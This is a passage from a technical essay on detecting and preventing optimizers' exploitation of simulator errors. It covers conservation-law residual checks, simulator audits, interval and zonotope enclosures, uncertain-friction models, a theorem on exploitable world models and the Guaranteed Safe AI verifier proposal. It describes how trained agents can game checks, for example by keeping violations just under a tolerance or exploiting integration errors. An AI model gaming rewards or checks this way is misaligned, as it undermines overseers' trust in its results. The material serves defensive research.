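| Faults traced to the correct law | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Wrong constants identified | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

These figures come from tests on whole trajectories. Without noise, attribution recovered the values of the incorrect constants to within about one part in ten million. When no constant was at fault, as with the missing term, it did not identify one. But it needs very clean data, so it suits simulator output much better than recordings from a real robot.

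Simpler methods did nearly as well when they used the same residuals. The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test traced 14 of the 15 faults to the correct law. Another test compared the raw states of two simulators started identically. It detected all 15 faults, even with noise, but couldn't identify which law had failed. So most of the benefit comes from having a good list of laws, and an engineer can get that benefit without the paper's more advanced algebra.

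Screening still works when the formulas in that list are slightly wrong. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael changed every coefficient by about 0.01 per cent, it still traced at least 14 faults correctly. With errors of 10 per cent, it traced only three to five. The inaccurate formulas caused no false alarms, so an engineer who has to measure a robot's masses is more likely to miss a fault than to report one that doesn't exist.

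**False alarms** came instead from cutting each trajectory into short blocks and treating the blocks as independent, even though blocks from the same run share its starting energy and drift. In one setting, this raised the false-alarm rate to 10.2 per cent instead of the intended 1 per cent. Comparing whole trajectories kept the highest rate to 1.4 per cent.

They also ran Acrobot with a motor and friction, which is closer to what an optimizer produces. Their program had to discover the energy balance from the recorded motion and use it to work out the damping. When it averaged the power at the start and end of each update, it succeeded in 14 of 15 configurations, with errors of at most 0.33 per cent. When it used the power at the start alone, it found a clear result in only two, and its damping values were wrong by up to 96 per cent.

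An ordinary training run may not reveal such faults. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gave a learning agent extra reward for bringing Acrobot's energy closer to the level needed to swing it upright. They calculated the energy from a simulator in which one link had twice its correct mass. The agent learned about as fast as with the correct energy, so the error was not visible in its learning curve.

### An audit of released simulators

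Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also compared published versions of Gym, Gymnasium (its successor) and the MuJoCo library. They made 350 pairwise comparisons across eleven environments, using the same starting states and commands in both versions. They found no changes in the dynamics, and the results were bit-for-bit identical in 275 of the pairs.

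They do not find this surprising, since the projects are well maintained. A comparison between versions also can't find an error that every version shares. Checking the invariants did reveal such an error in Reacher. The fingertip's reported position disagreed with the reported joint angles by about 6 × 10⁻⁹, although the geometry was correct. After each update, the code read the new angles but took the fingertip's position from an earlier stage of the calculation. Adding one function call reduced the disagreement to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The original error is too small to affect scores, but the same mistake could matter in a faster robot simulated with a longer timestep.

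Acrobot's timestep was a more serious obstacle. At Gymnasium's setting of *h* = 0.2 s, the simulated energy drifts by 0.355 per cent over 100 seconds, which is more than a 30 per cent error in a mass or length causes. The energy check therefore couldn't identify even large faults in Acrobot as Gymnasium distributes it. At *h* = 0.05 s, the drift fell to about 4 parts in a million, and the check could identify errors of 0.1 per cent.

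A smaller timestep helps the engineer find a wrong mass, but it also makes an exploit that depends on the long timestep disappear. For an optimizer's best trajectory, the engineer should therefore compute the residual at the original timestep first. If the trusted runs drift so much at that timestep that the exploit would be hidden, the engineer should conclude that the timestep is too long for a search.

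Chaos could also have produced a false finding. In a task that balances two linked pendulums upright, thirteen pairs of versions ended up far apart, in some cases as far as the range of reported values allows. After the first step, they had differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is a rounding difference. In one pair, the gap then grew tenfold about every 32 steps. At that rate, a rounding difference grows to 0.1 in about 470 steps, even if both versions have the same physics.

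Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael therefore judged each pair by its first step. Residuals are less vulnerable to this problem because the engineer computes them within a single trajectory. Even if two chaotic runs diverge completely, each should still balance its own energy.

### What a clean result leaves open

Satisfying these laws is necessary but not sufficient for correct physics. Acrobot's reported state has six numbers, and the states that satisfy its three laws form a three-dimensional set. A simulator that made the pendulum jump to a different position with the same energy would satisfy all three.

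A trajectory can satisfy every conservation law even if the model omits effects such as heat in the motors, so the engineer still has to compare the motion the optimizer selects with the limits of the real hardware.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's method does not cover walking and running robots. They included two such tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah, as cases where the program should find no exact polynomial law, and it found none. In these tasks, motors add energy, damping removes it, and the feet hit the ground abruptly. The reported state also leaves out the body's horizontal position. An engineer can still account for a walking robot's energy and momentum, but needs the simulator's contact forces to do so. The paper's detection rates don't measure how well that accounting would work.

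The planted faults also differ from the exploits in earlier sections. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested simulators with known faults, and no optimizer was trying to exploit those faults. They showed that residuals can identify a broken law in a small, smooth system, but did not test whether the checks would catch a creature that had evolved to exploit a broken law.

### Filtering after the search or penalizing during it

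An engineer can use these checks to reject finished candidates, or build them into the search so that violations lower the score. Filtering afterwards keeps the check independent, because the optimizer could not adapt to it during the search. But it can waste computation. If an exploit spreads through the population early, the filter may reject every candidate, and the engineer has to repair the simulator and start again.

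A penalty steers the optimizer away from the exploit during the search, but it also rewards reducing the *measured* violation. The optimizer may do that by finding physically correct motion, by keeping each violation just under the tolerance, or by finding an error the check doesn't cover. As with penalties on energy use, a violation will still raise the total score if it gains more than the penalty subtracts.

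The best evidence for checking during the search comes from robotic assembly. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, trained a simulated robot arm to put pegs into holes with clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. After each trial, a separate program sampled 1,000 points on or inside the peg and measured how far any of them had sunk into the part around the hole. The researchers compared four ways of using the result:

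| Use of the overlap during training | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| None | Never above 40% |
| Discard trials with more than 1 mm of overlap | Never above 40% |
| Reduce the reward as overlap increases | Never above 40% |
| Discard the worst trials and reduce the reward in the rest | 84.9–87.6% |

The range in the last row covers several definitions of success, from counting every insertion to counting only those with less than 0.5 mm of overlap. The combined method therefore produced more successful insertions even when they counted regardless of overlap. The researchers ran 1,000 trials of each trained policy on each of five random seeds. The comparison was entirely in simulation. The full system, which included other improvements, later succeeded in 83 to 99 per cent of trials on a real robot.

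Tang and colleagues reduced the reward by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1, instead of subtracting a penalty. This works only if the total reward is positive. Multiplying a total of −100 by 0.2 raises it to −20, so an agent with negative rewards would learn to seek overlaps.

The evidence for penalizing energy violations is weaker. *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization* (Chandra, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) penalized a simulated robot arm for commands that were inconsistent with its equations of motion, and added energy terms for some tasks. When the arm had to slide a block to a distant target, success rose from 85 to 92 per cent. Chandra, Mohan and colleagues attribute their results partly to the agent no longer exploiting the simulator's integration errors. But they measured success in the same MuJoCo simulator and did not report a separate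 accounting of energy, so the arm may have learned a better technique instead. The penalty also used masses and forces from MuJoCo, so it would share any errors in them.

Their penalty for pushing tasks shows how easily a physical check can go wrong. The printed formula compares the energy lost to friction with the change in kinetic energy, but leaves out the work that the arm does on the block. It therefore penalizes pushing a block at a steady speed, which breaks no physical law, because friction removes energy while the kinetic energy stays the same. A filter with this mistake would reject ordinary runs, so people would soon notice it, but a penalty could change which behaviour the agent learns without drawing attention.

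Penalizing violations of physical laws didn't help learned simulators in Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's experiments. They trained 84 neural networks to predict Acrobot's motion, most of them with such a penalty, and measured how many steps each could predict before its error exceeded a threshold. At their main threshold, no penalty weight improved on the unpenalized average of about 46 steps. The heaviest penalty reduced that average by 37 steps and made one-step predictions 64 times worse. The experiments tested simulators rather than controllers trained in them, so they don't contradict the result from robotic assembly.

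For most searches, the engineer can use one quick check during the search and save the others for afterwards. An overlap check is a good choice for the search when the task involves tight contact, because it is easy to compute and has worked in practice. The engineer should keep the energy and momentum accounts and the replay tests out of the score and apply them only to the winners. If the winners pass the overlap check but gain unexplained energy, the optimizer is now exploiting a different error, and the engineer should repair it before searching again. If the engineer added the energy account to the score instead, it would no longer be an independent check on the winners.

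## Bounding the simulator's numerical error by proof

A run can pass every check in the previous section and still be wrong. Some solvers deal with this by computing a set of states for each moment and proving that the set contains the exact solution of the equations. Such a set is called an enclosure.

If the engineer accepts a candidate only when every state in the enclosure is safe, integration error can't help the candidate pass. A larger error widens the enclosure, which makes the candidate harder to accept.

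An engineer who relies on enclosures will also reject some safe behaviour. Suppose a robot's hand really passes 3 cm from a shelf, but the enclosure reaches 5 cm to either side of the predicted path. The engineer has to reject the motion even though it is safe. Enclosures also take far longer to compute than ordinary simulations, so it makes sense to search with an ordinary simulator and compute enclosures only for the best behaviours it finds.

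### One step with intervals

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges. For example, [1, 2] + [3, 5] is [4, 7], and [1, 2] × [−3, 4] is [−6, 8]. The computer rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the exact answer stays inside the range. The result is often wider than necessary. If *x* is between 1 and 2, *x* − *x* comes out as [−1, 1], because the arithmetic treats the two copies of *x* as unrelated.

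Take the 1 kg mass on a spring with *w* = 10 rad/s, whose acceleration is −100 times its position. It starts at 80 mm, moving outwards at 0.5 m/s, and *h* = 0.01 s. By Taylor's theorem, its exact position after one step is

position + *h* × velocity + ½*h*² × (acceleration at some moment during the step)

That moment is unknown, but if the acceleration never exceeds 10 m/s², the last term, called the remainder, is at most ½ × 0.01² × 10 = 0.0005 m. The new position is therefore within 0.5 mm of 85 mm.

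The limit on acceleration depends on where the mass goes during the step, which in turn depends on the acceleration. *On a New Algorithm for the Computation of Enclosures* describes how the mathematician Lohner dealt with this circularity. The solver tries a range of positions for the whole step, say 70 to 90 mm. Anywhere in that range, the acceleration is between −9 and −7 m/s², so the velocity stays between 0.41 and 0.5 m/s and the position between 80 and 85 mm. Those positions all lie inside the trial range, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true motion does too. If they didn't, the solver would have to try a wider range or a shorter step. The limits on acceleration then put the position at the end of the step between 84.55 and 84.65 mm. The exact answer is 84.59 mm.

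The bound grows quickly if the solver uses only the 10 m/s² limit. After *t* seconds, the position is uncertain by 5*t*² metres, which is 5 cm after a tenth of a second and 5 metres after one second, on a spring that never moves more than 10 cm. Keeping more terms of the Taylor series, up to *h*³, reduces the remainder to about 0.4 micrometres per step.

### The wrapping effect

Even with no remainder, using boxes makes the enclosure grow. In a plot of the spring's position against its velocity divided by *w*, the true motion rotates any set of states by *wh* = 0.1 radians per step and leaves its size unchanged. But a rotated square doesn't line up with the axes, so the solver has to enclose it in an upright square that is 9.5 per cent wider. The next step rotates this bigger square, and the widening repeats. The enclosure becomes about 300 times wider with each full oscillation of the spring,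 and about 10³⁹ times wider in ten seconds.

This is called the wrapping effect. Halving the timestep makes it worse, at about 400 times per swing, because the solver computes twice as many boxes.

One remedy, also due to Lohner, is to turn the axes of the box with the motion. Another is to use a more flexible shape, such as a zonotope. A zonotope has a centre and a list of arrows, and it contains every point reached from the centre by adding each arrow multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. A square needs two arrows. Rotating a zonotope just rotates its arrows, and each new remainder adds a few more. With terms up to *h*³, the remainders for the spring total only about half a millimetre in ten seconds.

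By then the list has about 2,000 arrows, so solvers limit its length by replacing the shortest arrows with a box, which brings back a little wrapping. The right limit depends on the problem. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition between such tools. One of them, CORA, allowed 20 arrows per dimension for a car and 400 for a power grid.

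Zonotopes have flat sides, so they fit curved sets of states poorly. A pendulum's wider swings take longer, so a small box of starting states gradually stretches into a curved shape. A Taylor model represents this shape with a polynomial in the starting uncertainties, plus a small interval, called the remainder, that contains the polynomial's error. JuliaReach, another tool in the competition, first computes the polynomial without any guarantee. It then repeats the calculation with intervals to get a remainder, and tests the remainder with a fixed-point argument like the one above.

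### Proofs about chaotic systems

The best-known result from these methods is Tucker's proof, in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (2002), that the Lorenz equations, a three-variable system famous for chaos, have a strange attractor. Edward Lorenz had conjectured this in 1963. Tucker's program divided the starting states into small pieces and used interval arithmetic to bound where each piece went.

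The programs were written in C++ without a proof that the code was correct, and Tucker found and fixed some bugs in them (Immler, 2015). *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2018) certified Tucker's computations with a solver formally verified in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. *An implicit algorithm for validated enclosures of the solutions to variational equations* (Walawska and Wilczak, 2015) used sharper bounds to prove that another three-variable system, the Rössler system, is chaotic.

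### What current tools can handle

The 2026 competition has separate reports for different kinds of system, all with the same main title. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cover linear equations, Geretti and colleagues cover nonlinear ones, and Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cover systems with neural-network controllers. A selection:

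| Problem | Size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block (linear) | 125,000 variables | CORA: 1,193 s |
| Car powertrain with backlash (linear between contacts) | 51 variables | CORA: 227 s; JuliaReach: 0.009 s |
| Two coupled oscillators | 4 variables and an uncertain constant | JuliaReach: 0.4 s; CORA: 571 s; Ariadne: not finished |
| Car following a planned path | 10 variables | JuliaReach: 32 s; CORA: 152 s; DynIbex: 573 s |
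| Power grid after a fault | 15 variables and 27 algebraic equations | CORA: 299 s; no other tool finished |
| Quadrotor flown by a neural network | 12 variables | CORA: 33 s; CROWN-Reach: 3,466 s; JuliaReach: not proved |

Nobody solved the million-variable heat problem. The times aren't always comparable, because the tools sometimes solve different problems. In the car example, JuliaReach treated the disturbances as unknown constants, while the benchmark lets them change at any moment. The developers also tune their tools to each published benchmark, which an ordinary user may not know how to do.

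The tightness of an enclosure depends heavily on the method. In a seven-variable model of enzyme activity, one variable starts with an uncertainty 0.2 wide. After 20 units of time, JuliaReach's enclosure was 0.031 wide and took 0.9 seconds to compute. DynIbex split the starting set 64 times, ran for half an hour and ended with a width of 2.07. If JuliaReach's result is correct, DynIbex's enclosure is at least 66 times as wide as it needs to be.

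Some properties can be proved without computing an enclosure. In a model of three reacting chemicals, the concentrations always add up to 1. Four tools took between 25 seconds and nearly two hours on each version of the problem to bound the sum to within about 0.00001. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, took 0.2 seconds to show algebraically that the sum never changes, whatever the reaction rates. When a system has an exact invariant, an algebraic proof is worth trying first.

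### Contact, chaos and neural controllers

**Uncertain contact times.** Suppose a ball falls at 2 m/s and its height is known to within 1 mm either way. For one millisecond, some states in the enclosure have bounced and others haven't. A single box would have to include every velocity from 2 m/s downwards to nearly 2 m/s upwards, so a solver normally follows the two groups separately. The number of groups grows quickly with the number of contacts. If the four corners of a flat foot land at slightly uncertain times, they can touch down in 24 different orders.

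Althoff and colleagues include a gearbox in which two gears mesh without an impact from some starting states and only after several impacts from others. The original problem let a gear start anywhere across the full width of a tooth gap, but the competition uses a much smaller range because the outcome is so sensitive to the starting state. With that range, CORA and JuliaReach finish in two or three seconds. JuliaReach took only 0.17 seconds on a brake model with 1,001 switches, because a clock fixes the switching times almost exactly. In a spacecraft problem from Geretti and colleagues, the craft could abort its approach at any time between 120 and 150 minutes, and Ariadne generated so many possible trajectories that it never finished.

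**Chaotic motion.** An enclosure has to contain the real divergence between nearby states. If differences grow by a factor of *e*¹⁰ every second, as in the earlier tumbling-creature example, each extra decimal digit of precision keeps the enclosure useful for only another 0.23 seconds.

It can be easier to prove that the motion returns to a set it has already visited. CORA did this for three vehicles driving in a line with unreliable radio contact. It slightly enlarged the set of states at 50 seconds and checked that the vehicles' states later returned to the enlarged set, which showed that the vehicles would keep a safe distance forever. An engineer could try the same with a walking robot by proving that the states possible at one footfall lead back into the same set at the next.

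**Neural controllers.** A solver has to enclose both the network's output and the body's motion, and with each decision the uncertainty in one carries over to the other. The networks in Sasaki and colleagues' tests have at most a thousand neurons. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 boxes and used the Taylor-model library Flow* to enclose the motion. JuliaReach could prove the result only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower. No tool solved a spacecraft-docking problem, although simulations suggest that its controller works.

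Training a network on sets of states instead of single points can make the proof easier. In a navigation task, CORA needed 2.3 seconds for a network trained this way and 412 seconds for one trained normally.

These systems are all much simpler than a simulated humanoid. Describing the state of a humanoid with 25 joints takes 25 angles, 25 joint speeds and 12 numbers for the torso, 62 in total. Ten seconds of walking at 50 decisions a second takes 500 decisions, compared with 50 in the quadrotor test. None of the neural-controller problems includes contact with the ground, either. Splitting won't solve the problem, because halving each of the 62 ranges produces more than 10¹⁸ boxes. For now, an engineer could more realistically try to enclose the motion of one leg between footfalls, or of a simplified model of the body.

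### Rounding in the simulator's own code

Directed rounding takes care of the enclosure solver's arithmetic, but it says nothing about the numbers that an ordinary simulator produces. To bound those, the engineer needs a round-off proof for the simulator itself. In single precision, each basic operation gives the exact result multiplied by 1 + *d*, where *d* is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in size, provided the result is neither too large nor too close to zero. For a position update, this gives

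computed position = (*x* + *hv*(1 + *d*₁))(1 + *d*₂)

For a body 1 metre from the origin, moving at 5 m/s with *h* = 0.001 s, the error is at most 0.06 micrometres. At 100 km from the origin, the bound is 6 mm, which is more than the 5 mm the body should move in one step, so the proof would reveal the flaw that let the runner gain speed from rounding.

The formula holds only without overflow, so the proof must start from a range for every input and show that no operation can exceed the largest number the format can hold. Nobody could have completed that proof for Feldt's braking simulator, which could overflow. Yes-or-no tests, such as whether a foot is below the floor, are harder because the proof must cover both answers wherever rounding could change the result. The proof must also track how later updates magnify each error, which reintroduces the wrapping effect.

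In double precision near the origin, rounding error is usually much smaller than integration error. In the spring example, each addition is off by about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, while the remainder is 0.4 micrometres.

### What the engineer still has to trust

A proof about an algorithm may not apply to the program that runs. A compiler can rearrange operations so that they no longer round in the intended direction, and hardware can differ from its description. A proof that assumed rounding to nearest would not have held on the console where the *Super Mario 64* platforms rose.

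The proof checker may have bugs too. Isabelle reduces this risk by passing every step through a small kernel, so that most of its code can't produce a false theorem. KeYmaera X had such a bug in the 2026 competition, which its developers introduced while moving it to a new version of its programming language. On the car problem, the statement it proved no longer matched the one it was asked to prove, and a final comparison of the two caught this. Another tool, PRoTECT, found a safety certificate for the coupled oscillators, but its numerical solver was slightly unstable. The certificate is valid only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, which makes it good evidence of safety but not yet a proof.

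Comparing a rigorous program with an ordinary one also helps. The web page for *A Rigorous ODE solver and Smale's 14th Problem* includes a small program that follows many points with RK4 and checks that they land within the enclosures.

An engineer needs to check exactly which system a proof covers. In Sasaki and colleagues' report, the tool immrax models the controller as updating continuously, and it found a violation on a pendulum problem. The three other tools modeled the controller as holding each command for 0.05 seconds and proved the same controller safe. The benchmarks also have discrete-time versions made with forward Euler. A proof about one of these versions treats Euler's errors as part of the system, so for a frictionless spring it would confirm the false energy gain that Euler produces.

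### What proof can do for each class of error

| Error | What a proof can establish | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Time stepping | A bound on the distance from the exact solution | The bound may be too wide to use |
| Rounding and overflow | A bound on the rounding error, and that no number overflows | The compiler and the hardware |
| Implementation bugs | That the code computes what its specification says | The specification and the proof checker |
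| Contact handling | A bound on the numerical error, if the solver covers every possible order of impacts | Whether the contact law is right |
| Actuators, fluids and materials | That the solver follows the given formulas accurately | Whether the formulas are right |

The last two rows matter most for an optimizer that exploits a bad formula. Given the simple drag law for the flapping disc, an enclosure solver would prove that the disc produces 3.1 newtons of thrust however short its strokes are. The proof would be correct for that law, but a real disc would still barely move the robot.

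## Writing uncertainty about the physics into the formal model

No solver can correct a wrong drag law like the flapping disc's, because the error is in the equations. The engineer can instead replace the exact law with a range of possible forces, wide enough to include the real one, and accept a behaviour only if it works for every force in the range. The hard part is determining how wide the range must be.

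### Equations that allow several outcomes

An ordinary equation of motion gives one rate of change for each state *x* and command *u*:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*)

A differential inclusion gives a set of allowed rates instead:

d*x*/d*t* ∈ *F*(*x*, *u*)

Any path whose rate of change stays inside the set is a solution, so one starting state can lead to many futures. To prove a behaviour safe, the engineer has to show that every future is safe.

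The simplest way to build such a set is to keep the ordinary equation and add a disturbance of limited size, such as a gust of wind or a slight tilt in the floor. The disturbance can change at any moment, and the engineer assigns no probabilities to it.

The model needs a set of possible friction forces even when the engineer knows the friction coefficient exactly. If someone pushes gently on a block at rest, friction takes whatever value cancels the push. If the equation gives only one friction force for each velocity, with zero friction at zero velocity and full friction at any other, it has no solution for a gently pushed block. The block can't stay still, because nothing cancels the push, and it can't start moving, because friction would then be stronger than the push. The equation does have a solution if friction at zero velocity can take any value between full friction in one direction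 and full friction in the other.

### A block with uncertain friction

A robot slides a 1 kg block along a level table towards the far edge, 1.5 metres away. It wins a point if the block stops in the last 30 centimetres. The engineer knows only that the friction coefficient lies between 0.3 and 0.5. While the block slides forwards, its velocity *v* obeys

d*v*/d*t* ∈ [−4.9, −2.94] m/s²

where the two ends are −0.5 and −0.3 times gravity. At rest, a sideways push of 2 newtons certainly won't move the block and a push of 6 newtons certainly will. A push of 4 newtons might do either, so the model has to allow both.

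The square of the speed falls by twice the deceleration for every metre travelled. A block launched at speed *v* therefore stops between *v*²/9.8 and *v*²/5.88 metres away. It stays on the table in every case if *v*²/5.88 is at most 1.5, which limits the launch speed to 2.97 m/s. This proof holds even if friction varies across the table, as long as it stays within the range.

Here is where the block stops if the coefficient is the same everywhere:

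| Launch speed | Coefficient 0.5 | Coefficient 0.4 | Coefficient 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 m/s | 0.90 m | 1.13 m | 1.50 m |
| 3.07 m/s | 0.96 m | 1.20 m | Falls off |
| 3.43 m/s | 1.20 m | 1.50 m | Falls off |

In an ordinary simulator with the coefficient fixed at 0.4, only speeds from 3.07 to 3.43 m/s win the point. An optimizer would therefore always choose a speed at which the real block might fall.

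Many engineers vary the friction at random during training, which helps but doesn't give the same guarantee. If they draw the coefficient uniformly from the range for each trial, the speed with the best average score is 3.43 m/s. At that speed, the block scores in half the trials and falls off the table in the other half. At 2.97 m/s it never falls, but it scores in only 37.5 per cent of trials. A fall lowers the average score no more than any other miss unless the engineers subtract points for it.

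Each additional uncertainty lowers the maximum safe speed. If the table might slope by one degree in either direction, it drops from 2.97 to 2.88 m/s.

### Ruling out energy gain

If the set is too wide, it will include motions that no real body could make, and the engineer won't be able to prove much. A dissipation inequality removes many of them:

change in mechanical energy ≤ actuator work

This is the usual energy balance, except that the engineer doesn't have to know how much energy friction and impacts remove, only that they never add any. The inequality must hold over every time interval, and work done by outside forces such as wind goes on the right-hand side.

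A formal model can give useful limits even when nobody knows the contact law. Suppose a 2 kg creature starts from rest on a fixed floor with no energy stored in springs, and its actuators supply 20 joules. Its centre of mass can't rise by more than 1.02 metres, however it bounces. The creatures that shot upwards after sinking into the floor would have broken this limit.

A set-valued impact law works the same way. It requires that the bodies don't move into each other after the impact, that the contact force only pushes, that friction stays within its limit, and that kinetic energy doesn't increase. The last condition excludes the impossible rebound of the leaning rod.

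When a ball hits two identical balls at 1 m/s, conservation of momentum and these conditions allow the last ball any speed from ⅓ to 1 m/s. If no energy is lost, the range narrows to between ⅔ and 1 m/s, and different solvers gave the two ends of that range. An optimizer that has to plan for the whole range gains nothing from picking the solver with the more favorable result.

The inequality wouldn't catch the flapping disc's false thrust. For that error, the engineer needs a range for the force itself, wide enough to include the wake's effects.

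### The edge of the validity domain

The range of 0.3 to 0.5 might hold only for a dry table and a block lying flat, at speeds up to 3.5 m/s. Those limits are part of the model. A proof must either show that the motion stays inside this validity domain or count leaving it as a failure.

This rule creates a new exploit if the formal model lists no possible next states outside the domain. The statement "every next state is safe" is then true there, because there are no next states to check, and an optimizer could get a perfect safety score by launching the block at 10 m/s. The model should instead allow *every* next state outside the domain, so that nobody can prove anything safe there.

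The same thing happens if two assumptions contradict each other, such as a minimum friction that is higher than the maximum. The engineer can test for this by using the prover to try to prove something absurd, such as that the block ends up on the ceiling. If the proof succeeds, the model has no solutions.

### What each class of error requires

| Class of error | What the formal model must state | What the engineer can then prove | What somebody must measure |
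|---|---|---|---|
| Time stepping | The continuous equations, and when each command takes effect | That an enclosure contains every allowed motion | Delays and the control rate on the real machine |
| Contact handling | No overlap, a friction range, and impacts that never add energy | Limits on stopping distance or rebound height | Friction and rebound at the speeds and angles that the behaviour uses |
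| Computer arithmetic | The number format and the rounding rule | A limit on rounding error, and that nothing overflows | Very little, apart from whether the hardware follows its specification |
| Actuators | Limits on torque, speed, power and heat, and an opposite force for every push | A limit on the energy available for a movement | Each motor near its limits, and all of them together on one battery |
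| Fluids and materials | A range of forces for each motion, with limits on frequency and strain | A range for the thrust or the bending | Forces on motions close to the winning ones |

Only arithmetic needs almost no measurement, because people designed the rules that computers follow. For fluids and materials, nearly everything rests on measurement.

### When an imperfect model ranks behaviours wrongly

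*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that an imperfect simulator almost never puts every behaviour in the right order, so an engineer who can't find a trustworthy range can't rely on the simulator's ranking either. The paper calls two models, such as a simulator and the real world, exploitable if they rank some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in opposite orders, meaning that policy A earns more expected reward than policy B in one model and less in the other.

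The main theorem covers problems with a finite number of states and actions. It applies when the optimizer can choose a certain policy or any other that picks each action with nearly the same probability. The two models are then exploitable unless they rank all the available policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the score in one model and lowers it in the other, taking a small step each way gives two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. To avoid this, every change must move both scores in the same direction. The paper proves that the two models then rank all policies in the same order. The theorem still holds if the optimizer is limited to policies close to the best, so discarding bad policies doesn't help.

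The theorem gives limited cause for alarm because it sets no minimum size for the disagreement, which could be a millionth of a point. It also doesn't show that an optimizer would find the two policies. The theorem doesn't apply to a short list of fixed policies. The paper finds no general guarantee of safety there either, but in its counterexample every possible model ranks the three policies in the same order, so nothing goes wrong.

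To ignore tiny disagreements, the paper sets a tolerance *ε* and counts a reversal only if the gap exceeds *ε* in both models. The reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for less by a factor *γ*, which makes the effective planning horizon 1/(1 − *γ*) steps. The model error *δ* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states, after any state and action. No reversal can exceed the tolerance if the horizon is at most

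*H* = ½ [1 + *ε* + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)]

With *δ* = 0.001 and *ε* = 0.5, the square root is 44.7 and *H* is about 23 steps. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second takes those steps in less than half a second. To extend the horizon to ten seconds with the same tolerance, *δ* would have to be about two in a million. Roughly, planning ten times further ahead requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

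Judging from the definition of *δ*, the formula is of almost no use for most physics engines. Suppose two deterministic simulators' predictions of a block's next position differ by a nanometre. Each assigns probability 1 to a state that the other assigns probability 0, so *δ* is 1, its maximum. *H* is then 1 + *ε*, or 1.5 steps, the same as if the predictions differed by a kilometre.

Random noise reduces this effect. If both simulators add noise with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre to a single position, a disagreement of 1 micrometre gives a *δ* of about 0.0004 and a horizon of about 36 steps. But the noise has to match the real system, because otherwise adding it only makes two wrong models look alike.

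A set-valued model can also rank behaviours wrongly. Judged by its worst outcome, a launch at 2.9 m/s is better than one at 3.2 m/s, because the slower block can't fall off the table. But if the true friction coefficient is 0.4, the faster block wins the point and the slower one stops short. Even then, the slower block stays on the table, as the engineer proved. When the set contains the real physics, the real system will score at least as well as the worst case.

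Some reinforcement-learning methods already plan for the worst case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions robust Markov decision processes, which allow a range of transition probabilities, and MOReL, which sends the agent into a state it can't leave whenever the model is too uncertain. MOReL's approach is close to treating leaving the validity domain as a failure.

### Testing the range against the real system

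In conformance testing, the engineer runs the real system and the model from the same starting state with the same commands, then checks that the measured result lies inside the predicted set. For the block, this means sliding it many times and calculating the friction from each launch speed and stopping distance.

Measurement error makes each result a range too. If the block leaves at 3 ± 0.05 m/s and stops after 1.15 ± 0.01 m, the average coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.42. The trial contradicts the model only if this whole range lies outside 0.3 to 0.5.

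A clear failure proves that the set is too narrow, but no number of passes can prove that it is wide enough. If the engineer takes the lowest and highest of 30 measured coefficients as the range, the next measurement still has about a 6 per cent chance of falling outside it. This assumes that the next trial resembles the first 30, but an optimizer will look for unusual states and might find a route over a greasy patch that none of the test blocks crossed. A very wide set passes easily but may be useless for proof.

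Some bounds follow from well-established physics, which supports them better than tests alone can. For example, friction won't speed up a block sliding on a fixed table. The exact friction range has no such support, so it makes sense to base proofs as much as possible on conservation laws and limits on stored energy, and as little as possible on fitted coefficients.

The uncertainty ranges that learned simulators produce need the same testing. The network in Singh's audit makes five predictions at once and uses their disagreement as its measure of uncertainty. At 100 steps, the disagreement ranked predictions well by accuracy. But a range of one standard deviation, which should contain about 68 per cent of outcomes, contained only 4.6 per cent. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of the network on new data. All of them predicted better than the original at one and eight steps ahead, but controllers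 trained inside 13 of them failed.

A runtime monitor continues the testing while the machine works, comparing sensor measurements with what the model allows after each short interval. A block launched at 2.9 m/s should lose between 0.29 and 0.49 m/s in the first tenth of a second. If it loses only 0.2 m/s, the friction is below the assumed range and the safety proof no longer applies. At that rate the block would slide 2.10 metres in total and go over the edge, but the edge is still 1.2 metres away, so a robot with a quick arm could catch it.

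If the robot can't reach the block, the monitor can record the fall but not prevent it. An engineer who relies on a monitor therefore has to prove that the backup action will still work when the alarm goes off. The proof requires a second, wider range of assumptions.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence by a co-author, describes three parts. A world model predicts what an AI system's output would do, a safety specification defines which results are acceptable, and a verifier checks the output against both before anyone acts on it.

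In the block example, the world model is the friction range with its validity domain, and the specification is that the block stays on the table. The verifier would approve a launch at 2.9 m/s and refuse one at 3.2 m/s. Its decision wouldn't depend on how the AI system came up with the launch or whether it was trying to exploit the model.

Critics mostly doubt the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules, so a proof would cover only a simplified picture of the world. The reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, as long as that is true. The friction range is a model of this kind, and for a block on a table the reply seems right.

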